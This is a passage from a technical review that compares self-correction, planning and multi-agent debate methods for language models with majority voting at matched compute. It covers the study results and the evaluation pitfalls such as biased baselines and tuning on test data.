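The number of votes, the temperature and the tie rule all affect the score, so a researcher who tries several versions can pick a flattering one. How unreadable answers are handled can matter even more. In one of Gui and colleagues' data sets, counting all unreadable answers as votes for the same wrong answer, instead of ignoring them, lowered the voted score by 49 points.

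Sajjadi Mohammadabadi wrote the plan for the main experiment before running it and computed a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. A public registry would have been stronger evidence because it also records the date independently.

Once the whole curve is available, it is easy to make the mistake of choosing the best $k$ on the test questions. The highest of several noisy scores is probably high partly by luck, so it overstates how well that $k$ will do on new questions. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated the same problem with 20 versions of a multi-agent system, none of them truly better than the baseline. Picking the version that did best on 100 questions overstated its gain by 6.9 points on average. Without a separate test of the winner, 24.6% of simulations led to a false claim of improvement, compared with 2.0% when the winner also had to pass a test on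 new questions.

The bias from choosing $k$ is probably smaller, because votes from the same pool share many answers, so their measured accuracies tend to be too high or too low together. It can favour the method or the baseline, depending on which one the researcher picks the best $k$ for. The simplest protection is to let the budget determine $k$. If $k$ has to be tuned, the researcher can choose it on one half of the questions and measure accuracy on the other half, then swap the halves and average the two results.

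## Do self-correction and planning methods beat plain voting at equal cost?

Many methods try to improve a model's answers by having it plan, check or rewrite its own work. Most of them make the model write several times as much text, and the same tokens could pay for a vote. These are five common ones, with the number of calls that typical settings need:

| Method | What the model does | Calls per question |
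|---|---|---|
| Plan-and-Solve | Writes a plan and then carries it out, all in one output | 1 |
| Self-Refine | Answers, then criticises and rewrites its answer three times | 7 |
| Reflexion | Judges its answer and, if it thinks the answer is wrong, writes a note on what went wrong and tries again, up to three times | 1 to 10 |
| Best-of-N with self-choice | Reads its own eight answers and picks one | 9 |
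| Tree of Thoughts | Proposes several next steps, rates them, continues from the best and backs out of dead ends | often dozens |

Rewriting can repair a wrong answer or spoil a right one. Suppose a model's first answers are right with probability $p$, and revision fixes a share $r$ of the wrong ones and breaks a share $d$ of the right ones. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, write the change in accuracy as

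$$\Delta = (1-p)\,r - p\,d$$

If revision fixes 20% of wrong answers and breaks 3% of right ones, a model that starts at 60% accuracy gains 6.2 points, but one that starts at 90% loses 0.7. Even in the first case, revision is worthwhile only if voting with the same amount of compute would add less than 6.2 points.

### The first broad test

In 2024, Wang, Jain and colleagues compared voting with six other methods: Plan-and-Solve, Reflexion, Tree of Thoughts, debate, least-to-most prompting (which splits a question into easier ones) and progressive hints (which feed earlier answers back to the model). They used five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and five main datasets: GSM8K, MATH, CommonsenseQA, HotpotQA and TheoremQA (university-level problems). They set a cap of 20 queries or 10,000 tokens, which allowed 20 samples for a vote, or ten attempts and nine reflections for Reflexion.

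Voting usually beat the self-correction and planning methods. On HotpotQA it only roughly matched them, and Plan-and-Solve did better there when it also used voting. Reflexion was consistently weak, apparently because the model could not tell when to try again. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether given answers were correct. The last column below, derived from their other figures, shows how often a judge would be right if it accepted every answer.

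| Dataset | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Verdicts that were right | Right if it accepted everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 99.2% | 15.6% | 93.7% | about 93% |
| MATH | 91.1% | 46.1% | 70.7% | about 55% |
| TheoremQA | 94.5% | 23.2% | 54.7% | about 44% |
| HotpotQA | 99.4% | 2.9% | 67.5% | about 67% |
| CommonsenseQA | 98.7% | 6.0% | 90.1% | about 91% |

On three of the five datasets, GPT-4's verdicts ranged from slightly less accurate to barely more accurate than approving every answer. A method that retries only after a negative verdict would leave most errors on those datasets uncorrected.

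Reflexion scored much higher when an answer key decided when to stop. On MATH, Reflexion with GPT-4 beat voting by a wide margin when it used an answer key, but it fell behind a vote over the attempts when GPT-4 judged its own answers. An answer key brings the score closer to pass@k because the method can keep trying until it happens to be right. Published Reflexion scores that rely on a key therefore can't be compared with voted scores.

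### The exception: Game of 24

In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24. On 100 fairly hard puzzles, GPT-4 with Tree of Thoughts reached 76%. Voting over GPT-4's ordinary answers scored far lower and stopped improving early. Tree of Thoughts kept its lead when both methods used equal numbers of queries and tokens. With GPT-3.5, however, voting did considerably better than Tree of Thoughts.

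Reaching 76% accuracy cost $159.87, or about $1.60 per puzzle at 2023 prices. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 propose the steps and the cheaper GPT-3.5 rate them, accuracy was 72% and the cost fell to $33.53. With the roles swapped, accuracy was only 38%, so good proposals mattered more than good ratings. The ratings still helped, since accuracy dropped steeply when a random choice replaced them.

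Voting is a weak baseline for this puzzle because several different expressions can equal 24, which may split the vote among correct answers. A calculator can check any expression, so a stronger baseline would sample ordinary answers until one passed. A user could then reach pass@k accuracy without an answer key.

The study used only 100 questions per dataset and reported no confidence intervals. Mirzaei estimates that a paired comparison of that size has a margin of error of 3 to 8 points either way, so chance could explain many of the smaller differences.

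### Thirty-six comparisons with confidence intervals

Mirzaei reran the test in July 2026 with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, using 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. Each entry below is a method's accuracy minus the accuracy of voting with the same number of generated tokens, read off the curve of accuracy against tokens. A dagger marks differences that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons within their column.

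| Method | 1.5B GSM8K | 1.5B MATH | 3B GSM8K | 3B MATH | 7B GSM8K | 7B MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer | +1.9 | +3.2 | −1.1 | +5.7 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
| Plan-and-Solve | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.7 | +4.9 | not run | not run |
| Reflexion | +3.9 | +1.7 | −1.4 | −1.5 | not run | not run |
| Debate | −5.2 | −5.6 | −2.3 | −2.4 | not run | not run |
| Self-Refine | −6.3 | −6.3 | −4.7† | −5.1 | −3.6† | −6.3† |
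| Reflexion, forced to retry | −5.0 | −9.0† | −5.3† | −4.2 | −5.5† | −10.1† |
| Best-of-8, model picks | −7.7† | −8.1† | −4.9 | −14.1† | −2.6 | −2.4 |

No method was reliably better than voting, and all ten results marked with a dagger are losses to voting. Only two of these losses, both on MATH-500, remained significant after correction across the whole table. They were best-of-8 with the 3B model (95% interval −20.0 to −8.4) and forced Reflexion with the 7B model (−15.0 to −5.7).

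The last three methods were below the baseline in all 18 of their comparisons. This is weaker evidence than 18 separate experiments would give, because methods in the same column share questions and baseline samples. Mirzaei also grouped these methods after seeing the results.

Neither Self-Refine nor Forced Reflexion beat a single greedy answer, so both would have failed even the usual, lenient comparison. In five of the six columns, Self-Refine scored exactly the same as the greedy answer while generating about five to six times as many tokens. In the sixth, it scored 58.7% and the greedy answer scored 61.3%. Either the rewriting changed few final answers, or it fixed as many as it broke. Forced Reflexion scored up to 4 points below the greedy answer.

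The ordinary version of Reflexion scored better mainly because it retried less often. The 1.5B model never retried on GSM8K or MATH-500. The 3B model stopped after its first answer on 77% of the GSM8K questions but only 31% of the MATH-500 ones. The same method can therefore produce a single answer with one model and a long series of attempts with another, and the final score does not show which happened. Mirzaei added the forced version, which skips the verdict, to test whether reflecting helps when it happens. With the 1.5B model on MATH-500, the forced version lowered accuracy from 46.0% to 43.3% and used more than four times as many tokens.

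### Picking an answer or counting the votes

Counting the votes among the same eight answers beat the model's own choice in all six settings, as the previous section mentioned. The table breaks these results down by question. Its numbers follow from the percentages that Mirzaei reports:

| Model and test | Questions where they differ | Only the model's choice right | Only the count right | Choice minus count |
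|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 30 | 2 | 14 | −8.0 points |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 55 | 2 | 19 | −11.3 points |
| 3B, GSM8K | 17 | 3 | 11 | −5.3 points |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 48 | 1 | 27 | −17.3 points |
| 7B, GSM8K | 8 | 1 | 4 | −2.0 points |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 24 | 2 | 4 | −1.3 points |

The gap was significant for the two smaller models but not for the 7B model. Mirzaei argues that it shrank because the larger model agreed with the vote count more often, not because it judged better when it disagreed. This is clear enough on GSM8K. On MATH-500, the model's choice was right in 1 of 28 decisive cases at 3B and 2 of 6 at 7B, too few cases to tell whether its judgement improved.

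An error in the first analysis shows how easily a method can include a vote without anyone noticing. The scoring program scored best-of-8 on the most common of the eight answers instead of the one the model chose. This made best-of-8 appear to match or slightly beat the baseline. Mirzaei noticed the mistake only because the best-of-8 score matched the voting score to the decimal.

Two results favour these methods when the analysis keeps only questions to which every method gave a readable answer. On those 109 MATH-500 questions, best-of-8 with the 7B model went from 2.4 points below the baseline to 2.7 above it ($p=0.024$). With the 3B model, Plan-and-Solve's lead grew to 8.5 points, though part of that comes from greedy decoding. The finding that nothing beat voting may therefore depend somewhat on the 1,024-token limit, but these subsets leave out many of the longest problems.

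The tests also cover only maths problems with a single right answer. Self-Refine's designers intended it largely for open-ended writing, where criticism can improve a text in many small ways and there are often no matching answers to count. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in question answering with one to three rounds of refinement. Llama-3.2-3B gained almost nothing, and some mid-strength models improved only a little for the tokens they used.

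### Agents that use tools

Repeating an attempt costs more when the model searches, because every attempt repeats the searches and rereads their results. Simhadri (2026) compared several additions to ReAct in *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two of the three tests, HotpotQA and FEVER (checking claims against Wikipedia), depend on searches, while GSM8K needs only a calculator.

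| Method | HotpotQA | Tokens | FEVER | Tokens | GSM8K | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, once | 38.3% | 9,162 | 62.2% | 3,508 | 75.7% | 3,720 |
| Vote over three runs | 44.4% | 27,846 | 63.3% | 10,752 | 79.2% | 11,434 |
| Model merges three runs | 42.8% | 35,398 | 66.7% | 15,037 | 87.7% | 13,945 |
| One run, then a revision | 39.2% | 12,399 | 63.7% | 5,996 | 85.9% | 4,752 |
| Reflexion with an answer key | 46.0% | 46,567 | 78.4% | 18,715 | 84.7% | 5,676 |

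Reflexion's results are of little use here because the program stopped retrying as soon as its answer matched the answer key. FEVER has three possible labels and Reflexion had up to seven attempts, so random guessing with the same stopping rule would score 94%. On HotpotQA, even with this advantage, Reflexion scored only 1.6 points higher than a three-run vote and used 1.7 times as many tokens.

Simhadri labels the merging row self-consistency, but another model call reads all three runs and writes the final answer. The natural baseline for this step is a vote over the same runs, which is why *Learning to Refine* (2025) uses one.

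The clearest evidence for self-correction is the GSM8K result, where one revision scored 6.7 points above the three-run vote and used less than half as many tokens. But Gemini's starting score of 75.7% is surprisingly low for grade-school problems, given that Mirzaei's 3B model got 83.3% with one greedy answer. The ReAct format may have caused errors that a revision outside that format could easily fix. Comparing both methods with a plain chain of thought from Gemini would show whether revision does more than fix those errors.

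In a newer test, reviewing its own work without an answer key made a model perform worse. Yang and colleagues gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a low-cost reasoning model, 160 tasks in simulated apps. It completed 78 without the reviews and 55 when it reviewed its progress every two steps. Mistaken actions in such tasks can have lasting effects, so the model can't simply discard a bad attempt.

### What can usefully overrule a vote?

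Majority answers are sometimes wrong, so a method that replaced only the wrong ones with correct answers would improve accuracy. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) looked for such a method using 150 competition problems and three open reasoning models. They started from a 16-sample vote, which was right 78.4% of the time on average. They then collected eight more answers in one of three ways and replaced the vote's answer only if enough of the eight agreed on a different one. The change in accuracy is the number of errors fixed minus the number introduced, divided by the number of questions.

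A judge that only picks among the 16 original answers has limited room to improve on the vote. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the 16 only 43% of the time, so even a perfect judge would have raised accuracy only to 87.7%.

More reasoning by the same model hardly helped. Accuracy rose by 0.74 points when five of the eight new answers had to agree, and by 0.15 points when six had to. When the vote was wrong, the new answers usually either disagreed with each other or repeated the mistake.

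Running programs worked better. The same model wrote eight programs to compute the answer, and a computer ran them. With a threshold of six, they fixed 2.6 errors per 100 questions and introduced none. Both methods added eight outputs to the same vote, so the larger gain can't come from extra outputs. Some of it may come from asking the model for a program rather than from running it. In a separate test with gpt-oss-20b, Ma and Zhang used one set of programs and either ran them or asked the model to predict their output. The predictions never changed the voted answer. Running the programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points, though all 15 changes came from five questions.

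Help from a stronger model looked even more effective when compared only with the weaker model's vote. Letting Qwen3-30B overrule an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model raised accuracy by 14.0 points over that vote. But a vote over Qwen's eight answers alone scored 0.4 points higher than the combination, with an interval that includes zero, so the DeepSeek model's 16 answers used tokens with no measurable benefit. A method that brings in a stronger model should therefore be compared with that model's own vote.

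Other studies also found that outside checks can beat majority voting. In *Test-time Scaling Techniques in Theoretical Physics* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.4% on the hardest problems with a majority vote and 54.4% with a pipeline that used SymPy, a symbolic algebra program, to help select an answer. The percentages suggest a set of 11 problems, so the difference is about two problems. The comparison also didn't match the cost of the two methods.

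In programming, example tests can be used to check candidate answers. Yang and colleagues had each of five models write three programs for each of 100 problems. Choosing the program that passed the most example tests gave 453 correct submissions out of 500, while asking the model to choose gave 376. Much of that difference came from cases where the model returned no usable choice. When the researchers submitted the first available program in those cases, the total rose to 437. Example tests still did better, and the most any selection method could have scored was 457, because in the other 43 cases none of the three programs was correct.

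Trained verifiers have a mixed record against plain voting, and whether they are worth the compute seems to depend partly on the kind of question. Mirzaei cites a 2025 experiment by Zhang, Xu and colleagues in which a model of about 7 billion parameters, trained to check its own answers, beat voting. But the verifier that Singhi and colleagues tested needed eight times as much compute to match a vote. In *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, weighting each of 25 votes by a verifier's score raised accuracy from 38.5% to 40.0% on OlympiadBench but lowered it on two other tests. The average over five tests was 55.0% with the weights and 55.5% without them, for almost the same number of tokens.

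### Do larger and newer models change the result?

*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) presents the most direct challenge to plain voting. It tested five open models with 20 billion parameters or more. Each model reviewed and continued its own work for three, six or nine steps, and the results were compared with a vote over the same number of separate samples. The sequential system, which also voted over the answers from its steps, did better in 43 of 45 comparisons. The largest gap was on AIME 2025, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with six steps and 30.0% with six separate samples.

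The length limit may explain much of this lead. Each step or sample could use at most 4,096 tokens, so a solution that needs 10,000 tokens fails as a separate sample, but the sequential system can continue it in the next step. The size of the lead with nine steps fits this explanation. It was 7 to 33 points on AIME 2025, where solutions tend to be long, and 1 to 11 points on GPQA Diamond. The budget also doesn't count the earlier text that the model rereads at each step. A vote over fewer samples with a higher limit would better test whether revision itself helps.

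*CoRefine* (2026) describes a system that uses the model's confidence to decide whether to revise again or stop. In one test on AIME 2024, it scored 90.0% with about a fifth of the tokens of a 20-sample vote, which scored 90.6%. A fair comparison at equal token use would be with a vote over about four samples. A result on HMMT 2025, another student maths contest, is more convincing. With an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, CoRefine scored 11.7 points above the 20-sample vote with nearly the same number of tokens. Revision can therefore beat voting in some settings, perhaps when the system has a good signal for where to spend the effort.

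The most current test is the October 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, which charges every call at the provider's price. These are the results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 60 competition problems, with Anthropic's stronger Claude Opus 5.5 for comparison:

| System | Correct out of 60 | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Flash, one answer | 46 | $0.051 |
| Flash, two answers with a vote | 47 | $0.098 |
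| Flash, one round of critique and revision | 48 | $0.096 |
| Flash, three answers with a vote | 50 | $0.144 |
| Flash, three answers and a judge | 52 | $0.176 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one answer | 57 | $0.103 |

Revision used about as much compute as two answers and got one more problem right, which is no evidence of a difference. With Qwen3-Next, the only other model tested with revision, the score fell from 31 to 30.

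Judging did better than it had with the small Qwen models. Over all five low-cost models, the judge's choice was right on 185 of 292 sets of three answers, and the vote was right on 182. Using the first available answer when the judge returned none raised its total to 186. In both cases, the confidence interval for the difference between judging and voting includes zero. The judge also accounted for 12–21% of the total cost, enough to buy roughly 0.4 to 0.8 of another answer, so a vote at equal cost would have between three and four samples. At these prices, one answer from Opus was cheaper and more accurate than Flash with either a three-sample vote or a judge. At DeepSeek's off-peak rate, which is about half as high, both Flash options cost less than Opus but were still less accurate.

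## Do gains from several agents survive when the baseline votes?

Self-correction methods have a model reread its own work. In multi-agent methods, several models, or several copies of one model, read each other's work as well. In a debate, as described earlier, agents answer separately, revise their answers after reading each other's, and finally vote. In a mixture-of-agents, several proposer models answer first, and the models in the next layer each read all the proposals and write a new answer. After a few layers, a single aggregator model writes the final one. (Despite the name, the proposers can be copies of the same model.)

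Both methods start with independent answers to the same question, which a program could count as votes. Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* that the papers introducing these methods compared them with single models instead of with such a vote.

### Five agents with and without the debate

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, ran debates among five agents and also took a vote over the answers the agents gave before reading each other's. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's averages of their results over 14 pairs of model and benchmark are 67.0% for one answer, 74.7% for the vote and 71.5% for a two-round debate. The debate scored 4.5 points higher than one answer but about 3 points lower than the vote. The vote used only part of the debate's computation, so a larger budget can't explain the vote's lead. The debate scored higher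 than the vote in six of the 14 pairs, but a vote over more answers might have matched it in those.

Choi and colleagues explain the result by modelling debate as a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its current value. Here the value is an agent's belief in the right answer. Messages can raise or lower that belief in any one debate, but on average it doesn't change.

A simple copying model shows what this requires. Suppose $m$ of $K$ agents are right, and in the next round each agent copies the answer of a randomly chosen agent, possibly its own. Each agent is then right with probability $m/K$, so the expected share of right answers doesn't change. The key assumption is that agents are no more likely to copy a right answer than an equally common wrong one.

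Copying doesn't change the average agent's accuracy, but it does change the vote. If five agents are each right with probability 0.6, a vote over their first answers is right 68.3% of the time. After one round of copying this falls to 63.5%, and after many rounds all five agents give the same answer, which is right 60% of the time. The debate has then turned five votes back into one. (For questions on which the usual answer is wrong, copying helps for the same reason, because the vote would have made things worse.)

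Real debates do somewhat better than the copying model. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, found that agents switched from a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%. Agents therefore became more accurate on average, which a strict martingale rules out.

Debate also makes agents' answers less independent. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, five debating agents all agreed on the same wrong answer on 16.4% of questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate samples. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that agents in ten-agent debates adopted the most common answer up to 85.5% of the time, and that conformity was already high when each agent saw only two others. A debate can therefore improve each agent's answer and still produce a worse vote.

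### Nine studies against stronger baselines

In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit of nine published studies, 53 of 123 gains over a greedy answer disappeared when the baseline combined several samples. Only 15 of those 53 gains had been clearly larger than chance variation, so some of the others may never have been real.

The multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average than baselines that sampled several times or had a matched budget, over 474 comparisons. They scored lower on average in all eight studies that had such baselines. They also scored 3.2 points lower on average than a single greedy answer, over a partly different set of comparisons. Many of the systems therefore did not justify their extra compute even under this more lenient comparison.

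These averages describe only the nine studies. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi chose the studies by hand, the first five without a search protocol, and most started from a sceptical position. One study supplied 180 of the 516 configurations, and leaving it out shrinks the average deficit from 4.2 to 2.9 points. The statistical model's predicted range for a new study also includes both losses and gains.

Results for the same method can also differ between papers. One multi-agent method by Ke and colleagues was 8.9 points ahead of the baselines in its own paper but 2.4 points behind in a later audit.

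Two of the nine studies matched a budget other than samples. Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single agents and multi-agent systems the same number of thinking tokens, which a model writes while reasoning before it answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reports that the multi-agent systems scored 0.7 points lower on average over 96 configurations. Half of those configurations were really one agent refining its own work, and without them the multi-agent systems scored 0.2 points higher, which is a tie. The budget doesn't count the tokens that agents read in each other's messages, so the multi-agent systems probably used more tokens in total to reach that tie.

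Very small budgets seem to favour several agents. In the audited data, multi-agent systems were 7.7 points ahead with 100-token chains of thought, but 1.2 to 3.5 points behind with 500 tokens or more. A single agent that has to stop after 100 tokens may not finish its reasoning, while several agents can get further together.

Kim and colleagues (2026) gave single agents and coordinated teams the same maximum number of iterations on tasks that require tools. The audit covers 18 of their comparisons, all on programming and command-line tasks. On average, the team scored 4.2 points below the single agent, though it scored higher in five comparisons. This evidence is rough because some of the test sets were small and iterations can vary widely in how much text they use. Kim and colleagues also found that the benefit of coordination levelled off once a single agent solved about 45% of the tasks.

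### Debate against votes in controlled tests

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment used Llama-3.1-8B on 250 MMLU-Pro questions. Debate scored 56.7%, 1.5 points below a voting baseline with the same token budget (95% interval −6.5 to +3.5). This makes an advantage of more than 3.5 points for debate unlikely, but doesn't show that debate is worse. A two-layer mixture-of-agents clearly lost to the baseline, scoring 7.2 points lower (−11.8 to −2.8).

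The placebo debate, in which agents read answers to unrelated questions, scored 55.0%. It used almost the same number of tokens as the real debate, so the relevant messages added only about 1.7 points, well within chance variation. Most of any gain from debate over a single answer on this test would have appeared without a useful exchange.

The broadest of the recent tests is the one by Ferreira and colleagues, published in September 2026. It covers 23 open models with between 0.6 and 109 billion parameters. Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, and the baseline was a vote over nine samples from the same model. Each task had 100 questions, and the table shows average accuracy over the 23 models:

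| Task | One agent | Debate | Nine votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU (academic multiple choice) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |

Debate beat one agent by 3.3 to 6.6 points on the last three tasks. Against a vote over nine samples, it tied on GSM8K and MMLU and lost by 2.3 points on CommonsenseQA. The debates generated about as much text as the nine samples, but they used 3.4 times as many tokens in total because agents repeatedly took each other's answers as input. That many tokens would have been enough for a vote over about 30 samples.

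In a separate test with ten mixed teams, a vote over the agents' first answers was 84.6% accurate, and accuracy rose to 87.2% after one exchange. It then stayed flat through the fifth round while token use grew, so a debate with many rounds is especially likely to be less accurate than a vote that uses the same number of tokens.

A technical fault at first made debate look worse than it was. Some reasoning models write tens of thousands of tokens per turn, and for five of them the debate transcripts filled the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle at once. This left the agents no room to answer, and the scoring program counted their empty answers as wrong. Debate initially trailed voting by 1.84 points, but the difference was 0.06 points after Ferreira and colleagues reran the affected debates with a larger window. Anyone who reports that debate lost to a vote should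 therefore check for empty answers.

A common limit on generated tokens can leave the opposite bias. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, allowed each method up to 960 generated tokens per question. Their debate has two agents and a moderator, who together make seven calls. One of the tests was MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts:

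| Model and test | Greedy | Three votes | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MuSiQue | 39.7% | 40.3% | 43.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, MuSiQue | 48.3% | 49.0% | 47.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 81.3% | 83.3% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 74.7% | 79.3% |

Debate was best in one of the four rows, MuSiQue, where the budgets were not equal in practice. The median vote used between 26 and 117 tokens, depending on the model, while the median debate used between 422 and 518. The unused tokens would have allowed many more votes.

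The extra votes might have mattered, because Llama's gain came from questions on which all three votes differed. Voting got 16% of those 74 questions right, and debate got 35%. When three votes tie, voting does no better than a single sample, so drawing more samples is the obvious alternative to a debate.

The last row is a poor test of either method. Ministral often produced garbled arithmetic at the temperature used for voting, which is why its vote scored 16 points below its greedy answer. Debate beat the vote in that row but still lost to a single call.

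### Results in favour of several agents

In contrast to most of these tests, Wunderlich and colleagues found that debate and mixture-of-agents scored higher than voting. They ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions and tried many settings of each method, using up to about 20 times the compute of a single answer. A single answer scored 64.3%. The best scores were 68.7% for voting, 70.0% for debate and 71.4% for mixture-of-agents, which used the same model in every role.

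They measured compute as estimated run time, based on the arithmetic a chip has to do and the time it needs to load the model. This measure gives less weight to reading than a plain token count does, since a chip can process all the tokens of a prompt together, so it favours methods that reread a lot. But more compute would probably not have let voting catch up, because its accuracy stopped rising at around 10 samples.

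Chance is a more serious concern. Each score has a margin of error of about 3 points either way. Based on the estimates in the section on experimental designs, a paired comparison on 1,000 questions would have a standard error of roughly 1 point. Mixture-of-agents' 2.7-point lead would probably be statistically significant, but debate's 1.3-point lead might not be. Both leads also come from comparing the best of many multi-agent settings with the best of only a few vote sizes, which favours the multi-agent methods.

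Even so, luck in picking the best setting is unlikely to explain the whole gain. A small mixture with three proposers and one aggregator also beat the best vote, scoring 70.1% with only four outputs per question. This is the strongest evidence that having a model read several answers can work better than counting votes among them.

This result is hard to reconcile with Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's 7.2-point loss for mixture-of-agents on the same benchmark. The larger model may be better at merging answers, although Wunderlich and colleagues also found efficient mixtures with the 8-billion-parameter version. The scoring rules may also matter. Wunderlich and colleagues had the model pick one of the listed options at the end, so every method returned an answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counted an unreadable answer as wrong, which hurts a method that ends in a single output more than one that votes over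 many outputs.

In *Beyond Solo and Consistency*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to make debate more efficient by removing unhelpful messages. Their method, conditional progressive pruning, trains a small extra model to select which earlier answers each agent receives. The agents were three low-cost models, Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1-nano and Mistral Small 3.2, and they debated for three rounds.

The baseline was stronger than usual. Ye and colleagues normalised token costs across the three models and raised the number of votes above nine until voting cost about as much as debate. They also credited voting with its best score at any size up to that budget:

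| Method | Hard MATH problems | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes from all three models | 64.0% | 62.7% | 66.2% |
| Votes from Grok only | 58.5% | 63.3% | 61.0% |
| Full debate | 65.7% | 67.5% | 63.7% |
| Pruned debate | 68.2% | 68.7% | 66.3% |

Pruned debate beat the best vote by 4.2, 5.3 and 0.2 points on three tests. Each test had only 100 questions, so the standard error is typically about 3 points and none of the leads is clearly beyond chance. A rerun of the maths test with a newer Grok model gave a lead of 2.7 points. These results are consistent with a modest real advantage, but they are not enough to support Ye and colleagues' claim that they end the dispute over debate.

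The pruning model also trained on 98 to 150 questions with known answers per benchmark, while the vote used none. The vote could have used the same questions, for example to give each model its own weight.

It is also unclear how much the pruning contributed. On MMLU-Pro, it kept an average of 17.5 of 18 possible messages, yet the score was 2.7 points higher than with full debate. Removing so few messages is unlikely to have caused such a large gain, and chance is a simpler explanation.

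The third favourable result comes from Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Remember and Reweight*. Their method, R²-MAD, is meant to fix a known weakness of debate, that a wrong majority tends to persuade the agents who were right. Each agent has a memory of past debates on similar questions, including who turned out to be right. The agent reads the most relevant cases, and the program uses that record to mark each of the other agents' answers as more or less trustworthy.

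Three agents debated for up to three rounds, and the baseline was a vote over nine samples. The scores are averages over four benchmarks. The last column converts the tokens that R²-MAD used into ordinary samples, based on Jin and colleagues' counts for economics questions:

| Model | Nine votes | Plain debate | R²-MAD | Samples for the same tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.3% | 57.1% | 60.7% | about 12 |
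| Qwen3-8B | 70.6% | 77.1% | 78.0% | about 5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 47.6% | 48.4% | 50.5% | about 16 |

The baseline with nine votes made as many calls as a full debate but did not use the same number of tokens. With equal tokens, it would have more than nine votes for two of the models and fewer for Qwen3-8B, whose debates often stopped early because the agents agreed.

The memory is a bigger problem for the comparison. Jin and colleagues built it from several hundred labelled questions per benchmark, which the voting baseline did not use. They also tested a single agent with the same memory, on two models and two benchmarks. It averaged 62.0%, about the same as nine votes without the memory (62.3%), while R²-MAD averaged 66.3%. Debate therefore improved on a single answer with memory, but the paper does not include the natural baseline, a vote over nine answers that each use the memory. For two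 larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini, it includes no voting baseline.

With Qwen3-8B, the memory made no difference. R²-MAD scored slightly higher without the retrieved cases in its prompt (78.2%) than with them, and plain debate already beat nine votes by 6.5 points. Most of that gain came from the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, where plain debate scored 82.1% and nine votes scored 67.1%, a difference of 20 problems, which is too large for chance.

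The length limit may explain debate's lead over voting, as it may have explained the results in Sharma and Chopra's tests of step-by-step revision. Each answer could have at most 6,144 tokens, and Qwen3 tends to reason at length. An agent that reaches the limit before finishing gets another try in the next round. Here too, a vote over fewer samples with a higher limit would be a better test. If debate still led, this would be one of its clearest gains over voting.

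None of these studies compared its method with a vote that had the same budget, the same labelled data and equally careful tuning:

| Study | What it held equal | What still differed | Lead over voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wunderlich and colleagues | Estimated run time | Number of settings tried | 1.3 points (debate), 2.7 (mixture) |
| Ye and colleagues | Normalised token cost | Training on labelled questions | 0.2 to 5.3 points |
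| Jin and colleagues | Number of calls in a full debate | Tokens, memory of labelled questions | 1.4 to 7.4 points |

### When the agents know different things

In nearly all of these tests, every agent read the same question. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that the agents' messages then can't add information about the answer, because each message depends only on the question, earlier messages and chance. An ideal reasoner could therefore answer just as well from the question alone.

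The proof leaves open whether debate can beat voting, because language models are far from ideal reasoners. A model can miss something that follows from the question, and another agent's message may point it out. The proof implies only that any gain must come from extra computation, which voting also provides.

Messages between agents can add information when each agent holds a different part of the evidence. Suppose three agents each see one fair coin toss, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. All three tosses together determine the answer, but any one or two leave both answers equally likely. If the agents can't communicate and each guesses at random because its own toss favors neither answer, a majority vote is right only half the time, however many samples they draw.

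Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this idea with the split-evidence puzzle described earlier. Five agents have to choose among four candidates. All of them see the same four criteria, which favour a wrong candidate, and each also sees two of six further criteria, which favour the right one. The agents have to share their private criteria to find the answer. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B on 200 puzzles:

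| System | Accuracy | Tokens per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |
| Random guess | 25.0% | none |
| Debate with irrelevant messages | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| Debate with split evidence | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Vote over five samples with split evidence | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Vote over 30 samples with split evidence | 1.0% | 23,002 |

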